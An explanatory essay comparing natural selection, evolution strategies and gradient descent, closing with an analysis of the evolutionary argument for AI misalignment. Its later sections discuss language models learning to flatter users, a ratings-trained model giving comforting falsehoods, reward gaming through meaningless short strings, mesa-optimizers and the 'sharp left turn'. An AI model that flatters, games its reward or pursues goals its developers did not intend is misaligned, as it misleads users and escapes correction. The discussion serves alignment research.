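Suppose a woman always calls heads, and the coin is loaded towards heads. Her call is probable and useful, so $p$ and $u$ are high. But she does not know the coin is loaded, so her call is a lucky guess, and both $v$ and her sightedness are zero. Now suppose an engineer has an even chance of thinking of a design ($p = 0.5$) and half expects it to work ($v = 0.5$). If the design works perfectly, $u = 1$ and its sightedness is 0.25.

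Simonton also defines creativity, as $(1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$, so that a creative idea is improbable, useful and surprising. The engineer's design scores 0.25 on this measure too. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) gives these numbers as an example of an idea that is equally guided and blind. Simonton concludes that the most creative ideas must be largely blind, but this follows from his definitions, because raising $p$ or $v$ increases sightedness and reduces creativity. Someone who thinks experts have the most creative ideas because they know what is likely to work would reject the definitions.

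The variable $v$ is also difficult to use because it depends on what someone knows. When Simonton applies the formula to mutations, he has to refer to what an organism "knows" about their fitness, adding "whatever that may mean". The loaded-die test doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge, so it is easier to apply to bacteria and machines.

Kronfeldner accepts that guidance comes in degrees but denies that blindness does, since blindness is the complete absence of guidance. Simonton replies that people with poor eyesight can be more or less blind. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because even if "blind" strictly means having no guidance, we can still call one search blinder than another, just as we can call one room quieter than another when neither is silent.

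### Guided variation in culture

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who pioneered the mathematical study of cultural evolution, use "guided variation" in a narrower sense. In their models from the 1980s, people learn a practice from others, improve it through their own experience, and pass on the improved version.

*Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) simulates this process alongside selection. In the guided version, learners copy a trait from anyone and then alter it, and large upward changes are more likely than downward ones. As with Nettle's singers, either process alone can produce the same trend. Selection works better in larger populations because they are more likely to contain an unusually good variant.

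The simulation assumes the upward tilt, so it can't explain where the tilt in real people's learning comes from. Campbell would say that people's habits of learning came from earlier selection. The tilt may also lead people away from what is useful. Mesoudi mentions the argument that many societies independently adopted blood-letting as a medical treatment because the idea appeals to human psychology. If so, variation was guided towards treatments that seemed right, whether or not they cured the patient.

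Mesoudi (2021), in *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive*, urges researchers to study the different sources of direction in cultural change. He disagrees both with researchers who reject cultural evolution because people create new practices deliberately and with those who insist that new practices arise blindly and only selection gives culture a direction.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

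Could a search method be so good that it didn't need any knowledge of the problem? In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that, in one precise sense, it could not. Take a finite set of candidates, each with a score, and any two search methods, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that never test the same candidate twice. Then

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here $f$ is one way of assigning scores to all the candidates, $d_m$ is the sequence of scores that the method finds in its first $m$ tests, and the sum covers every possible $f$. Across all possible problems, a given sequence of scores turns up equally often whichever method we use, so no method finds good candidates faster on average than any other.

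A dial with three settings, low, middle and high, is enough to show this. Each setting either works or fails, which gives eight possible patterns. One person always tries the middle setting first and another always tries the low one. This is how often each succeeds on the first try:

| Patterns | Middle first | Low first |
|---|---|---|
| The five in which the middle works if anything does | 4 | 2 |
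| The other three | 0 | 2 |
| All eight | 4 | 4 |

Starting in the middle is twice as good on the five patterns in the top row, but its losses on the other three exactly cancel that gain. Using the first result to choose the second setting doesn't help either, because each of the remaining settings works in two of the four patterns in which the first setting fails.

The theorem still allows some methods to work better than others in practice, because it averages over every possible problem with equal weight. Nearly all of these problems have no pattern. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ ways to mark each of a million candidates as a success or a failure, and fewer than one in 500 of them has a description even ten bits shorter than the full list. The problems people face are unusual because they do have patterns. Similar bridges tend to bear similar loads, and a program that sorts one list correctly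 will probably sort the next. A method that exploits such patterns can beat blind search on almost every problem people want to solve, and do worse only on problems they will never meet.

This supports part of Campbell's theory, since a method has to suit a class of problems to beat blind search on it. But the theorem doesn't show how the method came to suit those problems. The person who starts in the middle may have learned from other dials, or may simply prefer the middle. Campbell's claim that reliable guidance comes from earlier selection is about history, so it needs historical evidence.

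### When a language model proposes the changes

Since 2023, researchers have built evolutionary searches in which a language model writes the variants. The best-known early example is FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature*. People supply a crude program for solving a problem and an evaluator, a second program that scores solutions. The system then repeats four steps:

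1. **Propose.** It picks two of the better programs found so far and shows them to the language model in order of score. The model writes a further version.
2. **Run.** A computer runs the new program and discards it if it crashes or takes too long.
3. **Score.** The evaluator measures how good the program's output is.
4. **Keep.** The program joins the store from which the system draws later examples. The store consists of separate groups, so that one early success doesn't take over, and the system periodically replaces the weakest groups with copies from the strongest.

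One of FunSearch's problems was to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three points on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The language model wrote a short rule for deciding which point to add next, rather than listing the points itself, and the evaluator applied the rule and counted the points.

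AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses the same loop with stronger language models. FunSearch evolved a single short function and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve can edit programs hundreds of lines long and needs thousands. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969.

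The AlphaEvolve team also tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time. Results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, when the prompts left out background information about the problem, and when the team used only a small language model. So both the model's knowledge and the record of what had already worked contributed to the search. But these tests compared better-informed proposals with less-informed ones, and none replaced the model with random changes.

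Joel Lehman and colleagues had made that comparison in 2022, in *Evolution through Large Models*. They put between one and five bugs into a small working program and measured how often a single edit fixed them all. The random edits came from genetic programming, an older technique for evolving programs. Their success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and they never fixed all five. The success rate of a language model trained on code changes fell only about linearly. We should expect this if a random edit has to fix every bug by luck, while the model has learned what correct code looks like. But the task was tiny and familiar, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to problems that nobody has solved.

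In Campbell's terms, the language model is a shortcut. Programmers tried things, kept much of what worked and published some of it, and training condensed the results into the model's weights. Campbell's warning about churches applies here too, since code and prose also survive because they are fashionable, easy to read or written by someone famous. The model's proposals will therefore lean towards these qualities even when they don't affect the evaluator's score.

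The loop adds a second source of guidance because the prompt includes earlier programs that scored well. Suppose the evaluator started rewarding shorter programs and nobody told the model. Its next proposals would be as long as before, so they would be blind with respect to length. After a few short programs had scored well and appeared in the prompts, the model would probably start writing shorter ones. Its proposals can therefore be guided by one criterion from the start and by another only later in the search.

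*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses mathematically how much such guidance speeds up adaptation. It compares three populations after a change in the environment. The first relies on natural selection alone and can take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour is rare at the start. Members of the second also learn and pass on what they learn. Members of the third generate several variants of themselves, test them, and continue from the best. If learning is effective enough, the third population adapts fastest and the first slowest.

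Extra variants always help in this model, but with diminishing returns. In the most favourable case, the rate of adaptation grows roughly as $2\log n$, where $n$ is the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On harder problems the gain approaches a ceiling, so proposing better variants can help more than proposing more of them.

More recent systems use more capable models and search on a larger scale. Lo and Zhao describe AIDE², a research agent from 2026 that repeatedly modifies its own code and tests the results, as the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine did. They also see a resemblance to evolution in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In that work, announced in September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. In 88 hours they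 had a proof that a smooth external force can make the equations break down in finite time. The agents spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

### Do users have to understand the guidance?

In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich use Sir John Franklin's expedition to show how much people depend on inherited techniques. The expedition set out in the 1840s to find the Northwest Passage and spent two winters trapped in Arctic ice, the second at King William Island. All the men died of starvation and scurvy in a place where the Central Inuit have lived for at least 700 years. The explorers were as intelligent as the Inuit, but two years wasn't long enough to work out how to live there.

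The Inuit didn't need a theory of why their tools worked. Boyd and colleagues point out that kayaks and bows depend on physical principles that only engineers of the last two or three centuries have known. People can evidently benefit from guidance they can't explain. It is less clear how much they must understand to maintain and improve a technique, which Boyd and colleagues list as an unsolved problem in their field.

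Understanding becomes more important when conditions change. Cziko notes that assumptions that once helped a search can later hold it back, as the belief that the sun circles the earth did in astronomy. Someone who knows why a rule of thumb works, and not only that it has worked, has some chance of predicting when it will fail.

Nobody can fully explain why the language model in FunSearch or AlphaEvolve proposes one change instead of another. This hardly matters for the grid problem, because anyone with a computer can check that no three of the 512 points lie on a line. Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. In that case, a good score shows only that the rule did well on the test workloads. But the rule was a short piece of code that engineers could examine before relying on it, and Google preferred it to a neural network trained for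 the same task partly because it was readable.

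## How similar are gradient descent and natural selection?

Unlike AlphaEvolve's short scheduling rule, a language model consists of billions of numbers, which gradient descent sets. People who compare AI with evolved creatures often treat gradient descent as a fast form of natural selection. Critics reply that the two processes share only small changes and some randomness. The mathematical link is closer than that, but it describes only how a population changes on average, not the process that produces the change.

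### From selection to a gradient

Take a network whose weights are a long list of numbers, $\mu$. Make a large population of variants by adding random noise to every weight, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each variant $x$ has a fitness $F(x)$, and the average over the population is $\bar F(\mu)$. If each variant leaves exact copies of itself in proportion to its fitness, the population's mean moves by

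$$\Delta\mu = \frac{\mathrm{E}[(x-\mu)\,F(x)]}{\bar F(\mu)}$$

This is the selection term of the Price equation, with the weights as the trait.

Now suppose we slid the whole population slightly to one side. How much would its average fitness change? The density of a bell curve at $x$ is proportional to $e^{-|x-\mu|^2/2\sigma^2}$. Its derivative with respect to $\mu$ is the density itself times $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, so

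$$\nabla \bar F(\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{E}[(x-\mu)\,F(x)]}{\sigma^2}$$

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, start from the same identity in different notation. The same average appears in both equations, and substituting one into the other gives

$$\Delta\mu = \sigma^2\,\frac{\nabla \bar F(\mu)}{\bar F(\mu)} = \sigma^2\,\nabla \log \bar F(\mu)$$

Selection moves a population's mean traits straight up the slope of log mean fitness, even though every variant arose blindly and nobody calculated the slope.

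Suppose there is only one weight, its value is 10, and fitness equals the weight. The slope of log fitness at 10 is 0.1, so with $\sigma = 1$ the mean should rise by 0.1. We can check this with two variants, 9 and 11, which have a variance of 1. Averaging them in proportion to their fitness gives $(9 \times 9 + 11 \times 11)/20 = 10.1$. With variants at 8 and 12, which are twice as spread out, the mean rises to 10.4, four times as far.

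Pretraining fits the formula because its error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. If a variant's fitness is that probability, raising log fitness is the same as lowering the error. For a very tightly clustered population, selection therefore matches gradient descent with a learning rate (the number that sets the size of each step) of $\sigma^2$.

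Biologists have a version of this result called the Lande equation. In *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, the change in a trait's mean is the slope of log mean fitness multiplied by the additive genetic variance, which is roughly the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* derives the shift in the same way, by weighting a bell curve of trait values by relative fitness, and then multiplies that shift by heritability. If selection raises the parents' mean height by one centimetre and heritability is 0.4, the next generation is 0.4 centimetres taller on average.

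Real populations vary more in some traits than in others. A population that varies a lot in height but hardly at all in beak shape will adapt mostly through height, even if beak shape matters more. Similarly, some forms of gradient descent rescale the step for each weight. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank derives a single equation for both natural selection and gradient descent, with one term for the slope, one for the rescaling, and others for noise and for influences such as momentum. The equation also covers Newton's method and Bayesian updating. It is so general that we can't learn much from it about what any one of these processes will produce.

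The slope in the derivation is also the slope of the population's average fitness, not of the fitness of the network at its centre. Averaging over a widely spread population smooths out peaks narrower than the spread. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of problems, the two slopes converge in large networks if the population's spread, $\sigma$, shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. If it shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit on some smooth problems.

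### One network, mutated and tested

Selection can follow a gradient even without a population. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that trains a single network. At each step, it changes every weight by a small random amount and keeps the changes if the error doesn't rise. A more lenient version also keeps changes that raise the error by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strict the test is.

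They proved that, for very small mutations, the average of many lenient runs follows gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. Under the strict rule, the average path still points down the gradient, but each step is about $0.4\sigma$ long regardless of how steep the slope is. The average points downhill because the test discards mutations that point uphill, and the sideways parts of the remaining mutations cancel out over many runs.

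In one test, the researchers trained a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 100 mutated networks was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. The match got worse with larger mutations. It also applied to averages, and in a test of the lenient rule, individual runs looked little like the path of gradient descent. Life on Earth is one run, so we can't use the theorem to predict a particular lineage from a slope.

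The noise differs too. Mutations in this model scatter equally in all directions, while the noise in gradient descent comes from the random choice of training examples, so it is concentrated in the weights that different examples would change in different directions.

### How far off is a random step?

The biggest difference is in how much each step wastes. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they agree and 0 when they are at right angles. For a random direction among $d$ weights, the average size of its cosine with the gradient, ignoring the sign, is about

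$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

In a model with a million weights, a random step of length 1 moves about 0.0008 along the gradient, half the time in the wrong direction. Nearly all of the movement is perpendicular to the gradient. With seven billion weights, the distance along the gradient falls to about 0.00001.

Gradient descent instead computes the direction of change that reduces the error fastest. Its usual algorithm, backpropagation, works backwards from the error to find the effect of every weight in one pass, which takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Averaging many random trials can also reveal the direction. But by the formulas in Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, getting within about 45 degrees of it takes roughly as many trials as there are weights, even when the slope is perfectly even and the scores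 contain no noise.

The Price equation shows where guidance enters each process. When blind mutations are equally likely to raise or lower each weight, the transmission term for the weights is zero, and all the systematic movement comes from selection, which guides which variants last. Gradient descent has only one parent and one offspring at each step, so fitness can't vary and the selection term is zero. All the movement is in the transmission term, because the gradient guides which variants arise. The two processes can still have the same average path.

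### Fine-tuning language models by mutation

On this arithmetic, mutating a language model's weights at random looks hopeless. Yet Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned models with up to eight billion weights using only 30 variants at a time. Evolution strategies, the family of methods they used, dates from the 1960s. In each round, a computer adds noise $\varepsilon_i$ to all the weights to make each variant $i$, scores the variants, and moves the parent by

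$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of variants, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations above the average variant $i$ scored. The parent moves towards variants that did well and away from those that did badly, and the computer then discards the variants. Because this method doesn't use backpropagation, it needs much less memory.

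The main test was Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO. GRPO is a standard form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the average of its group.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two of the same models and got a different answer. These are the Countdown accuracies, in per cent, with the better of two GRPO settings for the earlier study:

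| Model and method | Qiu and colleagues | Abdi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, evolution strategies | 37.3 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 14.8 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, evolution strategies | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 14.5 | 37.6 |

GRPO did far better in the second study than in the first, so the first probably compared evolution strategies with a weak version of GRPO. Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in implementation, tuning or evaluation as possible reasons. Their eight comparisons covered four tasks and two models. GRPO was ahead in seven, usually by three or four points, so evolution strategies still came surprisingly close.

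Dailey and colleagues tracked the variants, and their results help explain how 30 can be enough. In a run on small Sudoku puzzles, after a certain point nearly every variant was worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving. A large random change damages a trained network, but it does less damage if it happens to point slightly uphill, so the differences between the damaged variants still carry information about the slope. Smaller mutations produced some variants that beat the parent, but progress was slower because random bumps in the score obscured the differences.

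Evolution strategies use offspring to estimate a direction of improvement and then discard them, so they are a hybrid of blind variation and an estimated gradient. They can improve even when all the offspring are worse than their parents. A natural population couldn't, because those offspring make up its next generation.

Most of the movement is still wasted. Dailey and colleagues estimate that a model with seven billion weights moves about 15,000 units sideways for each unit in a useful direction. Sideways movement does little harm if the score barely changes in most directions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites evidence that this is true in fine-tuning, where the score curves in relatively few directions.

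But evolution strategies may weaken skills a model already has. Abdi and colleagues tested a model's general common sense while training it on Countdown. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but common-sense accuracy kept falling, ending about 10% below its best. With GRPO, it stayed stable. After 500 rounds, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. Moving the weights in directions that don't affect the score could plausibly damage abilities that the score doesn't measure, though the study measured only one older skill.

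Training a model from scratch by evolution is much harder than fine-tuning one. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model with populations of up to 1,048,576. The largest population reached a slightly lower error than a conventional network of similar size trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data, but took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. This isn't a clean comparison of the two methods, because the evolved network used only 8-bit whole numbers, which ordinary gradient descent handles badly.

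A kind of mutation that takes less computation made such populations practical. For a block of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary noise takes 16.8 million random numbers. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, can draw one number per row and one per column, then multiply the two to get the noise for each weight, so it needs only 8,192. According to a formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), this adds about 0.1% to the relevant measure of sampling noise for a block of that size.

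### Genomes, generations and sex

Natural selection and gradient descent also change different things. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) points out that selection shaped the brain's layout and its learning rules, while gradient descent is itself a learning rule. On this view, training a network resembles the learning a brain does in one lifetime. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, largely agrees in a reply, but notes that psychologists such as Steven Pinker give lifetime learning a smaller role. This disagreement matters for the argument from human evolution, in which selection is the counterpart of training.

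A rough count supports Byrnes's side. The human genome has about three billion letters and an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or roughly 30,000 connections per letter, so the genome can't list the strength of each connection. It can still specify a great deal through general rules, so the count doesn't show that instincts are weak.

Genes also act through development, which coordinates the effects of a mutation across the body. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, argue that machine learning has no equivalent. They compare machine learning to twentieth-century evolutionary theory, which treated adaptation as a gradual statistical shift and left development out.

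Gradient descent gets feedback much faster than natural selection, since a training step takes seconds and a human generation takes about 25 years. But the number of steps isn't so different. Our ancestors have gone through roughly 250,000 generations since they split from those of chimpanzees, and a model that trains on ten trillion tokens in batches of ten million takes a million steps. The larger difference is in how much information each step provides. A gradient has a separate entry for every weight, while an organism's number of offspring is a single figure that doesn't show which genes helped.

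Genes come in discrete versions, called alleles, and selection can only make an allele more or less common. Chance also changes how common alleles are. In a population with an effective size of 10,000 individuals, an allele with an advantage much below 0.005% spreads or disappears almost entirely by luck. Gradient descent can adjust a weight very slightly in response to a tiny slope, although noise from the choice of examples can hide very small slopes too. The contrast is weaker for traits such as height, which depend on so many alleles that the population's mean can change almost smoothly.

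Sex lets a population combine improvements that arose in different individuals. The physicist David MacKay estimated the benefit in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, where the fitter half of each generation reproduces, a population without sex gains at most about one bit of information per generation. With sex, the gain can grow with the square root of the number of genes, to about a hundred bits for 10,000 genes. Gradient descent combines information more directly, by adding up the parameter changes that would reduce the loss on each example in the batch, though opposing changes cancel out.

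Sex also creates a conflict that gradient descent doesn't seem to have. Some genes spread even though they harm the animal that carries them. In mice, a group of genes called the *t* haplotype does this by disabling competing sperm that don't carry it. Weights don't compete to be copied, so they can't spread this way.

Finally, a population can split. If birds with long beaks and birds with short beaks both do well while those in between starve, one species may become two. No living bird then has the average beak length, and the derivation above no longer applies because it assumed a single bell curve. Gradient descent follows a single set of weights, which can't split in this way, so developers who want variety have to train several networks.

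### Does training select what is already there?

A large network starts with random weights and contains an enormous number of smaller networks. Perhaps training mostly finds a good one of them and strengthens it, which would make gradient descent look more like selection from existing variety.

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed a version of this in 2018, in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network, removed the connections with the smallest weights, reset the remaining ones to their original random values, and trained again. Networks a fifth of the original size or smaller often learned just as well. When the same connections were given new random values, the networks learned more slowly and less accurately, so the original values had evidently been lucky. In larger networks, however, researchers later had to reset the weights to their values from shortly after the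 start of training, so the first training steps added something that the lucky initial values didn't provide.

In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues left the weights of a large random network untrained and chose only which connections to keep. The resulting network recognised images about as well as a smaller network trained in the usual way.

These results show that choosing which connections to keep can substitute for adjusting their weights, but not that the random network already had the ability in any useful sense. A thousand connections can be kept or dropped in $2^{1000}$ ways, so a large random network contains a good smaller one much as a block of marble contains a statue. Nearly all the information is in the choice of connections, and Ramanujan and colleagues used gradients to make that choice.

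### Reinforcement learning as guided trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because it involves real trial and error. It uses the same mathematical technique as evolution strategies to learn from scores alone. But evolution strategies randomly vary the weights, whereas reinforcement learning randomly samples words and then uses backpropagation to compute how each weight affects the probability of each word.

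The model's attempts draw on what it has already learned, so they are far better than random strings of text. But a new scoring rule guides them only after the first round, as with AlphaEvolve's proposals.

This dependence on the model's own attempts can stop learning. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and makes eight attempts, there is less than a 0.1% chance that any of them succeeds. When all eight fail, their scores all equal the group average, so the update is zero. This may have happened to the smallest model Qiu and colleagues tested, which had half a billion weights. It solved no more than 0.5% of Countdown problems after reinforcement learning, but 14.4% after evolution strategies, which could change the model before it had solved any problems.

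In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only amplifies those a model already has, by giving models many tries at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single try, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough tries, sometimes hundreds.

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves one problem 20% of the time and a harder one 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 60% and zero. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 10.5% to 30%. But the original model had a 92% chance of solving the harder problem at least once in 256 tries, and the trained model can no longer solve it at all.

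Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found contrary evidence the same year, in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many tries it had. The narrowing may also come partly from what developers reward. Sarkar and colleagues used evolution strategies to directly reward success within several tries, and report that this works.

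I think training can create a new ability by amplifying existing ones. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, it will complete the whole solution once in ten billion tries, which is effectively never. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the solution 35% of the time. The model can then solve a problem it effectively couldn't before, though training only amplified its success at each step. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, began with random chess moves and became stronger than the best existing programs through reinforcement learning alone.

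Each attempt carries little information about the target, however. A pass or fail provides at most one bit, falling to 0.81 bits if the model passes a quarter of the time and 0.08 if it passes once in a hundred. In pretraining, a passage of 1,000 tokens with an average error of 2 nats per token carries nearly 2,900 bits, though much of that is unpredictable detail that no model could learn. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab likewise estimate that reinforcement learning absorbs a roughly constant number of bits per attempt, regardless of its length. They found that adjusting a very small set of added weights worked as well as adjusting the whole model, as we'd expect if there is little to store.

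Reinforcement learning can change a model a lot. If a model has already learned both to argue honestly and to flatter, a single bit of feedback can be enough to indicate which one the grader prefers, and the choice affects everything the model writes.

### Guidance towards a score

Gradient descent is guided only with respect to the score, because the score's gradient contains no information about anything else. Suppose a company trains a customer-service model on customers' ratings. Two possible models could have different motives, where a motive is whatever inside a model produces its behaviour across different situations. One tries to solve the customer's problem, and the other tries to get a high rating. If every customer in training gives a high rating exactly when the problem is solved, the two models can behave identically and earn the same score. They would behave differently later,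 with a customer who is happy to hear a comforting falsehood.

In the loaded-die test, the training examples and the grader stay the same, and only the motive the developers hope for changes. Every update is then identical, so training is guided towards the score but blind with respect to the intended motive. The text a model learned from, its architecture and the biases of gradient descent still make some motives more likely than others, and they may well favour the one the developers want.

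In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, two training methods produced different behaviour from the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The researchers rewarded a model only for how close its answers were in length to the shortest correct ones. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers added a large enough penalty for straying from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without producing such strings, even with no penalty. The researchers suggest that evolution strategies favour solutions that still work when the weights change slightly, which a narrow trick may not. That explanation is untested, and the experiment covered only one task and one model.

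Byrnes makes the general point in his reply to CuriousApe11 that a model trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal, or even know what it is. Developers can partly address this by adding examples where the motives they want and don't want lead to different behaviour. In the customer-service case, they could include customers who would welcome a false reassurance and have an expert give that reassurance a low score. The different motives then lead to different scores, which affect the gradient. This works only for differences that the developers think to test and the grader can detect.

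## Does human evolution show that training cannot set an AI's goals?

The gap between a score and a motive is also central to the best-known argument from human evolution to AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in chapter 4 of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's main conclusion, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that by default we will lose control of superhuman AI. One reason, given in chapter 4, is that training may make an AI behave well without making it want what its developers want. Yudkowsky and Soares think natural selection has already produced this kind of gap in human minds.

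### The argument and its premises

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with squirrels. Hiding nuts makes a squirrel more likely to survive the winter and breed, but the squirrel can do it by instinct, without knowing this. Natural selection could produce such an instinct far more easily than a brain that understands winter, food and mating and plans accordingly. They think the human taste for sugar has a similar origin. Our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, so selection attached pleasure to certain tastes, which at the time were a good guide to useful food.

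People later invented things their ancestors never encountered. Artificial sweeteners taste sweet but provide almost no energy, and contraception allows sex without children. Many people know how the taste for sugar and the desire for sex evolved but use these inventions anyway.

The argument runs as follows:

- Natural selection favoured our ancestors' genes only so far as they contributed to inclusive genetic fitness.
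- Humans came to want other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship, which used to go along with fitness. They still pursue these things when the connection breaks.
- AI training likewise keeps whatever produces good behaviour during training, and nobody specifies the motives behind that behaviour.
- An AI will therefore probably come to want things that went along with high scores in training, and will pursue them even when they conflict with what its developers intended.

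Yudkowsky and Soares see an early example in language models, which were often rewarded in training for flattering users. They think some models acquired something like a basic drive to flatter, which persisted even when a user was losing touch with reality. As with the customer-service model described earlier, the training data didn't separate helping people from pleasing them.

A modest conclusion is that training can fail to give an AI the intended goals. The book's argument depends on a much stronger conclusion, that a superhuman AI grown by present methods will almost certainly have other goals. Most of the dispute is about how far human evolution supports the stronger conclusion.

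Yudkowsky had used the comparison long before the book. In an early essay in the online collection Read the Sequences, he imagines creatures that care only about genetic fitness. They have sex only to reproduce, and they give up candy as soon as it threatens their survival or reproduction. In the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues called the training process a "base optimizer" and used "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They treated natural selection as the base optimizer in the human case and a person making plans as the mesa-optimizer, and pointed out that the two can have different objectives.

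### The sharp left turn

In 2022, Soares also predicted that at some point some AI's abilities would start to extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while its good behaviour would not extend with them. He called this the "sharp left turn" and again used humans as the example. Our ancestors were not selected for building rockets, but their descendants reached the Moon, and by then people were also using condoms to avoid the reproduction that evolution had selected for.

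Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why an AI's abilities should extend further than its goals. Experience corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals. An AI that overestimates the strength of its bridges will see them collapse and can learn from this. But if it wants to cover the countryside in pointless bridges, it may never be corrected in this way, because wanting them isn't a mistake about how bridges work.

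Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replies that the human leap came from the ability to pass knowledge between generations. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. In most animals, everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass knowledge on, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as the genome, even if only one part in 10,000 of what they learned survived each generation. The calculation assumes that one update to a brain is worth at least one generation of selection. This is a guess, but culture would still be much faster even if the guess were off by a factor of a thousand.

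On this account, humans advanced rapidly because they stopped losing nearly everything they learned. AI developers already put most of their computing power into a few large training runs. They don't run billions of learning steps and then delete the result to make one small change to the training code, so there is no comparable amount of wasted learning for an AI to recover.

Pope still thought that progress could speed up sharply if AI systems did AI research, which they already do in part, or sought out their own training data. But he expected existing methods for aligning models to keep working. He listed eight such methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that none of the 88 pairings would conflict catastrophically. Most of these advances were efficiency improvements that people had designed, so they are reasonable evidence about the next improvement of that kind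 but weaker evidence about a system that redirects its own learning.

Byrnes thinks Pope leaves out much of what makes human learning powerful. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody gave them any new data. They generate ideas, pick out the ones that make sense, and build on them. By repeating this cycle, humans eventually invented condoms and nuclear weapons, which gave them choices that no ancestor had faced. In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI systems didn't do all of this to any significant degree. He concluded that we couldn't infer from their good behaviour how later systems that did would behave. He called the transition to such systems the "sharp left turn" and thought it might take years.

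AI systems have improved a lot since then. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations in 2026 sustained a cycle much like the mathematicians' for days. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof. Byrnes was more concerned with subjects such as philosophy and military strategy, where a learner often has to judge for itself whether an idea makes sense. We can also learn little about a prover's motives from a successful proof, since the proof is correct whatever the prover wanted.

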